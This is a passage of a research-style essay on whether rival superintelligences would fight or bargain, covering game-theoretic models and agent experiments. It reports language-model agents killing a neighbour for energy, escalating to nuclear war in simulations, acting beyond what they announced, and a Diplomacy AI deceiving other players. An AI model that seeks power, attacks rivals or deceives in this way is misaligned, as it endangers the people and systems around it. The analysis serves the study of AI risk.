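A also has to believe that B would retaliate. Once B had lost most of its resources, wrecking what A had taken wouldn't produce any pencils, so B, a pencil maximiser, would have no reason to carry out the threat. B could make the threat credible by handing the decision beforehand to a simple automatic system that A can inspect. This still takes some trust, but a simple machine is much easier to check than a superintelligence.

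*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out the best-known proposal for deterrence in this area, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Under MAIM, major powers hold back from pursuing destabilising AI projects because their rivals could sabotage them, for instance with cyberattacks. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence. Two superintelligences could threaten each other's data centres in a similar way, as long as neither found a way to protect its own.

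*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important parties already believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't. That may be less of a problem for two superintelligences, which could presumably work out the logic for themselves. The paper also predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving, and this objection applies better to superintelligences. If B expected A to become immune to retaliation next year, B would have a reason to attack before then.

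The same paper warns that states in such a standoff would want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals. This might make the AIs more inclined to seek power, although the paper acknowledges that states would train their AIs to favour them anyway. Deterrence between states could therefore help create two hostile AIs that would later have to deter each other.

### The race between attack and defence

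A strong defence makes A's victory less likely, but B has to finish it before A attacks. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race to find out whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, takeoff is the time from an AI's creation until it is free to pursue its goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The model assumes that an attack permanently disables any rival without a defence and that a finished defence stops every attack.

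1. A's takeoff begins first. A can attack once it has completed takeoff and then prepared an attack.
2. B's takeoff begins later, after a lag. B is safe once it has completed takeoff and then prepared a defence.
3. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, so it makes no difference to who is ready first. A ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus B's defence time.

This rule favours the attacker. Even if B could prepare a defence as fast as A could prepare an attack, B would lose because it started later.

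Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases in which the lag, attack time and defence time are each normally distributed. In the first, the means are 60, 6 and 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, and the probability of a single survivor is close to 1. In the second, the means are 15, 30 and 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, and the probability is about 0.003.

If the numbers are days, B's defence is ready on average 57 days late in the first case and 12 days early in the second. Defence takes 3 days in both, so the difference comes entirely from the shorter lag and the slower attack. The two middle rows of the table are additional calculations that each change only one of these.

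| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | B's defence is ready | Probability of a single survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 days late | Close to 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 3 | 33 days late | Close to 1 |
| 15 | 6 | 3 | 12 days late | Above 0.999 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 12 days early | 0.003 |

Neither change alone would save B. The figure of 0.003 also depends on knowing the lag to within a few days, and nobody can claim to know it that precisely. If the lag's standard deviation were 10 days instead of 3, the probability of a single survivor would be about 0.13.

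Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to be shorter if more projects are competing, and longer if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several AIs sharing power is the more likely outcome, partly because gaps between competitors are narrow. He also expects diminishing returns to intelligence and physical limits on how fast hardware can grow. But a gap that looks narrow by commercial standards might still be too wide for B, because a two-month lead is fatal if an attack takes six days.

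The model also leaves out how far A pulls ahead during the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, which is three months before its rival reaches the crossover. In the model, such a gap makes no difference once B has a defence, because a finished defence works against any attacker. That is hard to believe if A has become far more capable than B, so the model probably understates the danger of a long lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a later version could make the chance of victory depend on the two sides' relative capabilities.

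### Whether the first agent would attack

The simple model assumes that the first agent will attack if it can. If A can choose, it compares attacking with leaving B alone. Suppose A has 60 units in peace and would have 80 after a successful attack. If a failed attack would leave it with 55, A should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If failure would leave it with nothing, that chance must be above 75 per cent.

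Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attack to do the attacker fairly little harm. The attacker might lose trade or suffer retaliation, but it would survive, whereas a rival left alone might later overtake it and attack. They conclude that the first agent will almost always attack and the second will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Dropping the assumption therefore changes their prediction only slightly. Retaliation would matter most before the second agent has finished its defence, when a heavy enough penalty could still restrain the first.

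They also let the second agent attack. It can succeed only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the first agent's defence time. In their second numerical case, the attack time plus the lag is 45 days and the defence time is 3 days, so neither agent can eliminate the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that the second agent would rarely try anyway, because the first might strike while it was preparing.

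An agent that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a rival may already be preparing to attack it. However, defending helps a late starter only if it has time to finish its defences, so it helps little when the lag is long and attacks are quick. Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an agent that wants to be alone has to beat them all. With an independent 90 per cent chance against each of ten rivals, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of beating every one.

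All these versions rule out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the second agent has no reason to make concessions if the first would still gain by attacking afterwards. They accept that large gains from trade might change this and make it more likely that several agents survive.

### Finding the last flaw

Whether attacking takes longer than defending depends partly on how the two sides fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect much of the competition between AIs to take place in cyberspace. They cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage there when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as investment grows.

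Suppose B's software has 100 flaws that are equally hard to find, and B fixes every flaw it finds. If A and B each find one at random, A can break in unless they found the same one, so it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If B fixes 99 and A finds 10, A has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the one that remains. But if A also finds 99, its chance is 99 per cent again. When both sides work equally hard, B is safe only once it has found every flaw. In practice some flaws are easier to find than others, so the two sides would often find the same ones, which helps B.

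Two superintelligences might be good enough at finding flaws to reach the point where defenders have the advantage. Or they might keep adding new software, and new flaws with it, as fast as they fixed the old ones. The research that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite is weak evidence about a contest between superintelligences, because it appeared between 2005 and 2019, before AI systems could do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws. They also mention one author who is more sceptical that attackers have the advantage. Even secure software would not protect B from an attack on its buildings or power supply.

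### When armed peace costs more than war

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a defence works forever once B has finished it. A real defence would have to keep up with a rival that was also improving, and the resources this required could become a reason for war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that fighting can be more beneficial than settling even when both sides are rational and know all the facts. A peaceful settlement shares out what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, whose benefits can compound over time.

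Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation costly peace. If peace would cost the two sides more than war, it would leave them less to share, so no peaceful division could give both of them as much as they expect from fighting. For example, Coe attributes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to the cost of containing Iraq year after year.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose A and B would together lose 200 units in a single war, which would end the need for arms. In an armed peace, they would together use 4 units on arms every year. An annual discount factor of 0.95 means that a unit next year is worth 0.95 of a unit now. In today's terms, all the units used on arms would therefore total 4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80.

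- At a discount factor of 0.95, the arms cost 4 / 0.05 = 80 units, so peace is cheaper.
- At 0.99, they cost 4 / 0.01 = 400 units, so war is cheaper.

The two options consume the same number of units at a discount factor of 0.98. At 0.999, the arms would consume 4,000 units. Patience can therefore make elimination the better option, which is worrying because a superintelligence might be extremely patient. A paperclip maximiser could value a paperclip made in a million years as highly as one made today.

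This reverses a familiar result about repeated games, where agents that care more about the future usually cooperate more because they fear later punishment. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that an eliminated opponent can't punish anyone. In their model, two identical agents compete for a prize in every period and pay for arms whether or not they fight. War destroys part of one period's prize, but the winner has no rival afterward and keeps the whole prize in every later period. War can therefore break out even when neither side is growing weaker.

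McBride and Skaperdas tested this in a laboratory experiment with people. Each participant could take a guaranteed payoff from a settlement or gamble on a conflict, and the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a game played only once. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive. Whether it applies to two superintelligences depends on what they would actually stand to lose.

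Several changes to the example would make armed peace cost less than war again. War might permanently destroy resources. If those resources would have produced 5 units every year, war would cost 100 units at a discount factor of 0.95 and 500 at 0.99. Armed peace would then cost less however patient the two agents were. The winner might also have to stay armed against hidden copies or new rivals. Coe counts any costs of peace that remain after a war as part of the cost of war. If these came to 2.5 units a year, war would cost 200 + 250 = 450 units at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 400 for peace.

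*The Costs of Conflict* adds that models of this kind usually treat the destruction from war as independent of how heavily the two sides are armed. If more arms mean more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely. For example, if A and B's arms, at 4 units a year, raised the losses from a war from 200 units to 500, peace would be worth keeping despite the spending on arms. Cheaper defences would help too, since arms at 1 unit a year would cost only 100 units even at 0.99.

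Coe points out that two sides pay for arms for the same reasons that they fight, which are hidden information and promises they can't trust. Both would be better off if they could safely disarm. Even if A and B couldn't agree on how to divide everything, they might still be able to verify a limit on weapons, which would let them spend less on arms while they continued to disagree.

### Keeping apart

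Distance gives a defender time. If A and B occupied star systems four light years apart and A sent weapons at a tenth of the speed of light, B could see the launch 36 years before the weapons arrived. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the 40-year journey would add 40 years to A's attack time but nothing to B's defence time. Distance would help much less against weapons travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, which would arrive only about two weeks after the light from their launch. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could build such weapons, or stop them.

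Distance also makes it harder to know what a rival is doing. A's information about B would always be at least four years old, so A might have to prepare for the worst. The two would also probably start out close together. If rival companies built them at about the same time, both systems might depend on the same power grids, networks and chip factories. They would have to get through that period before distance could protect them, and either might attack to stop the other from claiming the resources of space first.

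Needing different resources could protect them much sooner. Suppose that, in the earlier example, A holds all the iron, which suits paperclips, and B holds all the carbon, which suits pencils. Each values what it holds at 50. If a war destroyed a fifth of all the resources, the rest would be worth 60 to the winner. Even with the large first-strike advantage from the start of this section, attacking is worth only 0.8 × 60 = 48 to A and 0.6 × 60 = 36 to B. Both figures are below 50, so neither has a reason to attack, and they can coexist without trusting each other's word.

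This works only if the two goals require different resources. Both agents would still want computing power and energy, and one that had little of either would be tempted to take more from the other. Different needs are therefore more likely to help once each agent has enough of both to run and defend itself.

### Lessons from nature

Living things with conflicting aims rarely wipe each other out, and some people expect the same of humans and a misaligned AI. They argue that such relationships usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore plankton. They also argue that greater capability needn't change this, because it makes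 cooperation and avoidance easier, not just killing.

The point about capability is partly right. If A came to need half as many resources to eliminate B and half as many to guard against it, the comparison would not change. But the two amounts need not fall together. If eliminating B took only 20 units, then at a discount factor of 0.99, guarding against it would have a lower discounted total only if it took less than 0.2 units a year. A rival superintelligence, unlike jellyfish, might also become more dangerous while left alone.

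The examples are also a biased sample because they leave out species that others drove to extinction. Defenders of the argument concede that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, whose habitat people wanted for something else. A maximiser that wants every atom would put its rival in much the same position. Mutualism offers some protection, as it does for bees, but only while the stronger side can't easily replace what the weaker one provides.

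So the argument gives little reassurance to a superintelligence that another could safely eliminate. It is more persuasive for two of similar strength, each able to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. The argument's closest analogy for them is rival criminal gangs, which often lose less by looking for new markets than by trying to destroy each other. But gangs still kill each other's members, and a gang can usually survive a rival's attack, while a superintelligence might not.

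## Experiments with artificial agents

In theory, two agents with rival goals can usually do better by settling than by fighting, and wars come from distrust, the advantage of surprise or bad information. Researchers can test parts of this theory by putting artificial agents in a shared world. To test whether incompatible goals themselves lead to war, they would have to vary how far the goals conflict, keep everything else the same, and let the agents either fight or settle. Most experiments so far have varied something else, such as the supply of food or the wording of the instructions. These experiments can show what sets off fighting between agents that already have something to compete for, but not how much of the fighting comes from their goals.

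### When one agent's power is another's loss

If two agents want opposite things, we would expect one to gain power only at the other's expense. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, proves a version of this, in a project supervised by the AI researcher Alex Turner. POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the best result an agent could expect if the other agents kept to their present strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. For an agent A facing B, it is roughly

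POWER_A = E_g [ max_a E( R_g(a, σ_B) ) ]

where g is one of A's possible goals, a is an action open to A, σ_B is B's strategy and R_g is A's reward under goal g.

The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only if every player is playing its best response to the others.

A coin game between two players, A and B, shows why. Each chooses heads or tails. A wins 1 if the choices match, and B wins 1 if they differ. If both always choose heads, A wins 1, but B could have won 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever it does, and the total falls to 1. The extra POWER in the first case came from the players' mistakes. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as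 agents become more skilled, which fits the idea that agents don't fight over resources until they are fairly advanced.

One reader objected that the theorem only formalises something obvious. Turner replied that he hadn't believed it at first, because he had expected the agents' total POWER to be the same however well they played.

The larger limitation is that players in a constant-sum game are strictly opposed, unlike the paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser. Stavrianos suspects, but doesn't prove, that players with identical rewards can all have as much POWER as in their best case. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games and identical rewards as the ends of a scale. Most pairs of superintelligences would probably be somewhere in between, where neither result applies.

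### Competing for position in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used simulations to measure power between agents whose goals are neither opposed nor in agreement. Two agents move around a small maze. One learns slowly and represents a human, and the other learns fast and represents a powerful AI.

1. Each agent gets a random goal, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every possible arrangement of the two agents in the maze.
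2. The slow agent learns how best to pursue its goal before the fast agent has learned anything, and then stops learning.
3. The fast agent learns the best response to the slow agent's fixed behaviour.
4. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of goals and work out how much reward each agent can expect, on average, from each arrangement. This is its power there.

They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all the arrangements. A correlation of 1 would mean that both agents favour the same arrangements, and −1 would mean that whatever is good for one is bad for the other.

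The maze had 31 cells, so the two agents could be arranged in 961 ways. Their goals were statistically independent, but their power was negatively correlated. For short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.1 per step, the correlation was −0.54. When the researchers stopped the agents from sharing a cell, it weakened to −0.45, because both agents now preferred to keep out of each other's way. For far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, the same rule strengthened the negative correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The fast agent's power was highest when it was close enough to trap the slow one in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly at a discount factor above 0.9.

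In a summary of the series, Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence that agents whose final goals don't compete still tend to compete over the means, at least in the settings tried. But the goals in these simulations are less separate than they sound. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so each has a stake in the other's movements even when they can pass through each other. By contrast, an AI that calculates digits of pi wouldn't normally care where a sand-counting AI is, as long as it has enough computers.

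An earlier experiment in the same series varied the agents' goals, so it comes closest to a direct test. In a world of only nine cells, the correlation was 1 when the agents always had identical goals and about −0.5 when their goals were independent. When the researchers gave the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise, the correlation reached zero at a probability of about 0.2. That figure depends heavily on this way of mixing goals, but the experiment shows that reducing agreement about goals can make agents disagree more about which positions are worth having.

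Disagreement about positions is very different from war. The agents have no weapons and nothing to bargain with, and their goals range only from identical to independent, never rival or strictly opposed. The slow agent also never adapts to the fast one. That may suit a model of humans facing a superintelligence, but two superintelligences would each respond to the other.

### Learning to disable a rival

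*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment in which two agents played a game called Gathering. Each agent earned 1 point for every apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

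The agents started with no strategy and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They learned to be much less aggressive when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even far-sighted agents had no reason to attack.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of the removal the "cost of conflict", but only the victim loses from it, while the attacker gains. Suppose 10 apples grow every 100 steps and the two agents normally take 5 each. Ignoring any apples the attacker misses while aiming, it gets 5.5 if it removes its rival for 10 of those steps and 7.5 if it removes it for 50. In bargaining theory, losses that both sides suffer discourage war. In this game, a longer removal raises the value of winning, much as a larger first-strike advantage would.

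Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival, and had reason to fear being peaceful when its rival was not. If both fired, they took turns being out of the game, so each had some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival never had the apples to itself.

Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunted the same prey and earned more if both were close by when one caught it. There, larger networks led to more cooperation. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to larger networks being better at learning the more complicated behaviour. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Two superintelligences would presumably find both aiming and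 coordinating easy, so these results are weak evidence about whether they would attack or cooperate.

In every version of Gathering, both agents wanted as many apples as possible. Their goals conflicted equally whether or not they fought, so differences in how much they fought came from scarcity, what an attack achieved and how the agents learned. They also had no way to agree on how to divide the apples. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide *SocialJax*, a faster set of environments for games of this kind, and check that each one sets individual interests against collective ones.

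### Language models with too little energy

Recent experiments often use language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of human writing to produce text. They need no training in the game because they can read a description of the situation and reply with an action. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulated world where agents lose energy at every step and die when they run out. The agents could move, stay put, send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

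In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so each could survive for about 20 steps. An agent that immediately killed the other could survive roughly twice as long, but would still die without outside help. The researchers ran the test with the standard instructions and again with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

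| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

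Five of the eight models never attacked, even though the situation was desperate and killing was one of their few options. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died. But one agent apologised to its neighbour and then announced that it was attacking.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. The figures support this only weakly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80 per cent. They don't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and one of six with the "game" sentence. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. One sentence about Gemini 2.5 Flash also reverses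 the pattern shown in the paper's table.

In a separate test, the models had to fetch treasure, and in one version the only route crossed a poisoned area that the instructions described as deadly. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When they had to cross the poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

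Reluctance to die and willingness to kill were quite separate in these results. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison and never attacked its neighbour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro always headed into the poison and attacked its neighbour half the time. If a simple survival instinct explained the attacks, we would expect the model that avoided the poison to attack more. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to doubt that an agent will treat a competitor as an enemy just because it wants to survive.

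The agents in the starvation test had no assigned goals, so assigned goals can't explain why some attacked and others didn't. The test compares how different models respond to scarcity and measures how much one sentence changes their response.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more elaborate experiment. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

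Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player that the change was an accident.

The models were strikingly warlike:

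- In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 16 games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.
- Eight options involved some concession, however small, and no model ever chose any of them. The most accommodating choice was to go back to the starting position, which the models made 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time.
- After 268 nuclear-level moves, the opponent stepped back only a quarter of the time.
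- Three players reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne's main text attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to simulated accidents that made its already extreme choices worse, though some of the footnotes describe them as choices.

These results give only limited support to the claim that enemies with incompatible aims won't compromise, because every game ended with a winner and a loser. If the models understood that only one side could win, any concession was a step towards losing, and the players' interests were almost strictly opposed. Bargaining theory also predicts little compromise in that case. The results would be more worrying if the models had refused a settlement that was plainly better for both sides than fighting.

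The scenarios also pushed the models towards aggression. Some told a player that it was the aggressor and that "this opportunity may not come again". In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they had to act before the balance shifted. Payne counts this as strong support for theories of preventive war. But a model that was told its opportunity might not return may only be repeating its instructions when it mentions this.

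### The same dispute with different players

Payne's most useful evidence on the role of goals comes from three games with the same scenario, a dispute that tested an alliance. The ladder of options went up to 1,000, and tactical nuclear use began at 450.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 turns |
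| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

The dispute was the same each time, but one game reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, while another never went beyond nuclear posturing, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Each pairing played only one game, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, how much the outcome changed with the players suggests that incompatible aims alone aren't enough to make two players fight to the end.

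Fear of a first strike also affected the models differently. In that scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2. In another game, Claude reduced its aggression after judging that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, the kind of mutual fear that Schelling described.

Payne describes similar differences in an earlier study with Alloui-Cros (2025), which covered nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so lost them many points, and Claude adapted to its opponents. Every model faced the same payoffs, so much of the difference must come from how developers had built and trained the models.

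Deadlines may also matter. In the nuclear crises against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne suggests that training with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of, had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until restraint meant certain defeat. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI, and he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. If he is right, a superintelligence that seemed peaceful in tests might behave very differently when it believed it was about to lose permanently.

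Bad predictions also played a part. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and expected at most a nuclear demonstration from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. The models' announcements did little to prevent such surprises. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude's usually matched at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The models could build a reputation, but they couldn't make binding commitments or inspect each other, so the experiment didn't test these remedies for distrust, which superintelligences might have.

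### Acting out human stories

Earlier studies had found language models quick to escalate. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) saw this in several models in simplified conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models considerably more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in the second study were also highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed and poor at accounting for differences between opponents.

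One explanation is that the models imitate the human writing they learned from, which includes war novels, histories of the Cold War and strategic studies that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. A model given a scenario in which a proud leader faces humiliation may continue the story as people usually write it. Payne suggests the strategic literature may have shaped how the models treat nuclear weapons, and Masumori and Ikegami also trace their agents' survival-seeking behavior to human text.

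A model told to lead a country doesn't necessarily want the country to survive, and nothing happens to the model if the country is destroyed. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about how an agent would pursue a goal of its own. A superintelligence that really wanted paperclips would have a great deal to lose, and so more reason to look for a settlement. It might also have more reason to attack if it thought its rival was about to attack.

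But imitated behaviour could still be harmful. If developers build superintelligences by extending today's methods, the systems could inherit habits from human accounts of war, including some that don't serve their goals. An exaggerated fear of looking weak, for example, could cause a war that neither side's goals required. Developers would have to worry about what their systems had learned about rivalry as well as the systems' goals.

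Human writing also contains plenty of bargaining. Payne cites work by Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) in which an AI played Diplomacy, a board game whose players compete for the same territory but often do better by negotiating temporary alliances. The AI showed impressive skill in negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. An agent that has learned from people can therefore draw on examples of both conflict and bargaining, and the prompt may determine which it follows.

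Changing a prompt doesn't always have a large effect. Masumori and Ikegami got similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases, so the word "kill" wasn't responsible for the attacks. But telling GPT-4o that it was in a game seemed to make it far less violent. Payne's models used nuclear weapons almost every time, even though they were playing an obvious war game. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will treat a rival would have to test it with many descriptions of the same situation.

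### An experiment that would vary the goals

Of these experiments, only the nine-cell grid world changes how far the agents' goals conflict, and it includes neither attacks nor agreements.

| Experiment | Agents' goals | What changed between runs | Ways to attack | Ways to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-cell grid world | From identical to independent | How often the goals were identical | None | None |
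| Maze | Independent | Foresight, and whether agents could share a cell | Blocking a corridor | None |
| Gathering | Both want apples | Scarcity, length of removal, and how the agents learned | Firing a beam | None |
| Starvation test | None assigned | The model and one sentence of the instructions | Killing the other agent | Sharing and messages |
| Nuclear crises | Those of opposing leaders | The models, the scenario and the deadline | Conventional and nuclear war | Concessions and announcements |

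A direct test could use the original contest between A and B over 100 units, in which the odds of winning don't depend on who attacks first. On each turn, the agents could attack, propose a division or a lottery, or leave each other alone. Agreements would be binding in half the games and unenforceable in the rest, and the only other difference between games would be the agents' goals. When agreements are binding, the bargaining model and the claim that incompatible goals lead to war give different predictions.

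| Goals | If incompatible goals lead to war | If bargaining theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent needs only 30 units | Peace | Peace |
| Each wants as many units as possible | War | A division that gives A 48 to 68 units |
| Each wants sole control of as many units as possible | War | A lottery |
| One wants as many paperclips as possible, the other as few as possible | War | Often war, since no settlement is better for both |

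The agents that want as many units as possible are the most informative case, because a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser are both of this kind. If they fought nearly as often as the strictly opposed pair even when they could make binding agreements, that would support the claim. If they settled with binding agreements but fought without them, distrust would be the better explanation. The researchers could then add a first-strike advantage. Attacks should become much more common once it passed 25 percentage points, the limit calculated earlier.

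Such a test would need far more games than most of these studies ran. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of attack from 10 to 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers would need about 62 games in each condition. Testing four kinds of goals, each with and without binding agreements, would take about 500 games for each model. Researchers would also have to repeat the games with different wordings, in case the agents were responding to a word like "war" instead of the payoffs.

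Language models would be the easiest agents to test, but a model told to want paperclips may only act as if it wants them. Agents that learn from rewards avoid part of this problem, because the reward shapes everything they learn to do. A version of the game Gathering could have red and green apples. If one agent earned points only for red apples and the other only for green, they would have nothing to fight over. If both earned points for red apples, they would compete for them. If one earned points for red apples and the other lost a point each time the first earned one, their goals would be strictly opposed. Researchers could move gradually from one case to the next while keeping the number of apples and the power of the beam that agents fire at each other constant. They could also give the agents a way to divide the field and enforce the division.

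## Conflicts between programs in use

Programs with fixed instructions already interfere with each other outside the laboratory. Volunteers have created thousands of automated programs, called bots, that edit Wikipedia, and criminals spread programs that take over other people's computers. These programs' objectives can't be changed by negotiation. If fixed and incompatible objectives were enough to make two systems enemies, we would expect to find enemies among these programs.

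### Counting fights on Wikipedia

The best-known evidence comes from *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017). The researchers studied edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years, starting in 2001, and identified 1,549 bots. They looked for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the article.

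Over the ten years, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans reverting each other. The average was 24 on the German Wikipedia and 185 on the Portuguese. These figures mostly reflect how much bots edit. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', and the gap between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much more the Portuguese bots edited. But pairs of bots tended to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. In pairs of humans, one person usually did all the reverting. Tsvetkova and colleagues called the bots' exchanges "sterile 'fights'" and suggested that they arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

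Geiger and Halfaker, two researchers with long experience as Wikipedia contributors, doubted this. For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They read the discussions behind individual cases, then sorted the rest using the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits. Of the reverts in articles, 95.8 per cent came from routine upkeep of links that forward readers from an alternative title to the right article or connect articles in different languages.

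One supposed fight concerned a page that forwarded readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. This counts as a revert because DarknessBot restored the earlier text exactly. But the two bots used the same code for this task and either would have made the other's edit, so any disagreement was between the two human editors.

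The largest case was a cleanup, though it looks even more like a war. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days, removing links that a new central database had made unnecessary. Its owner had obtained approval beforehand.

Geiger and Halfaker found that 93.9 per cent of reverts in articles drew no revert in return, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that bots revert each other in turn. The results probably differ because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same article. Two bots that tidy links across Wikipedia can revert each other many times without doing so twice on the same page.

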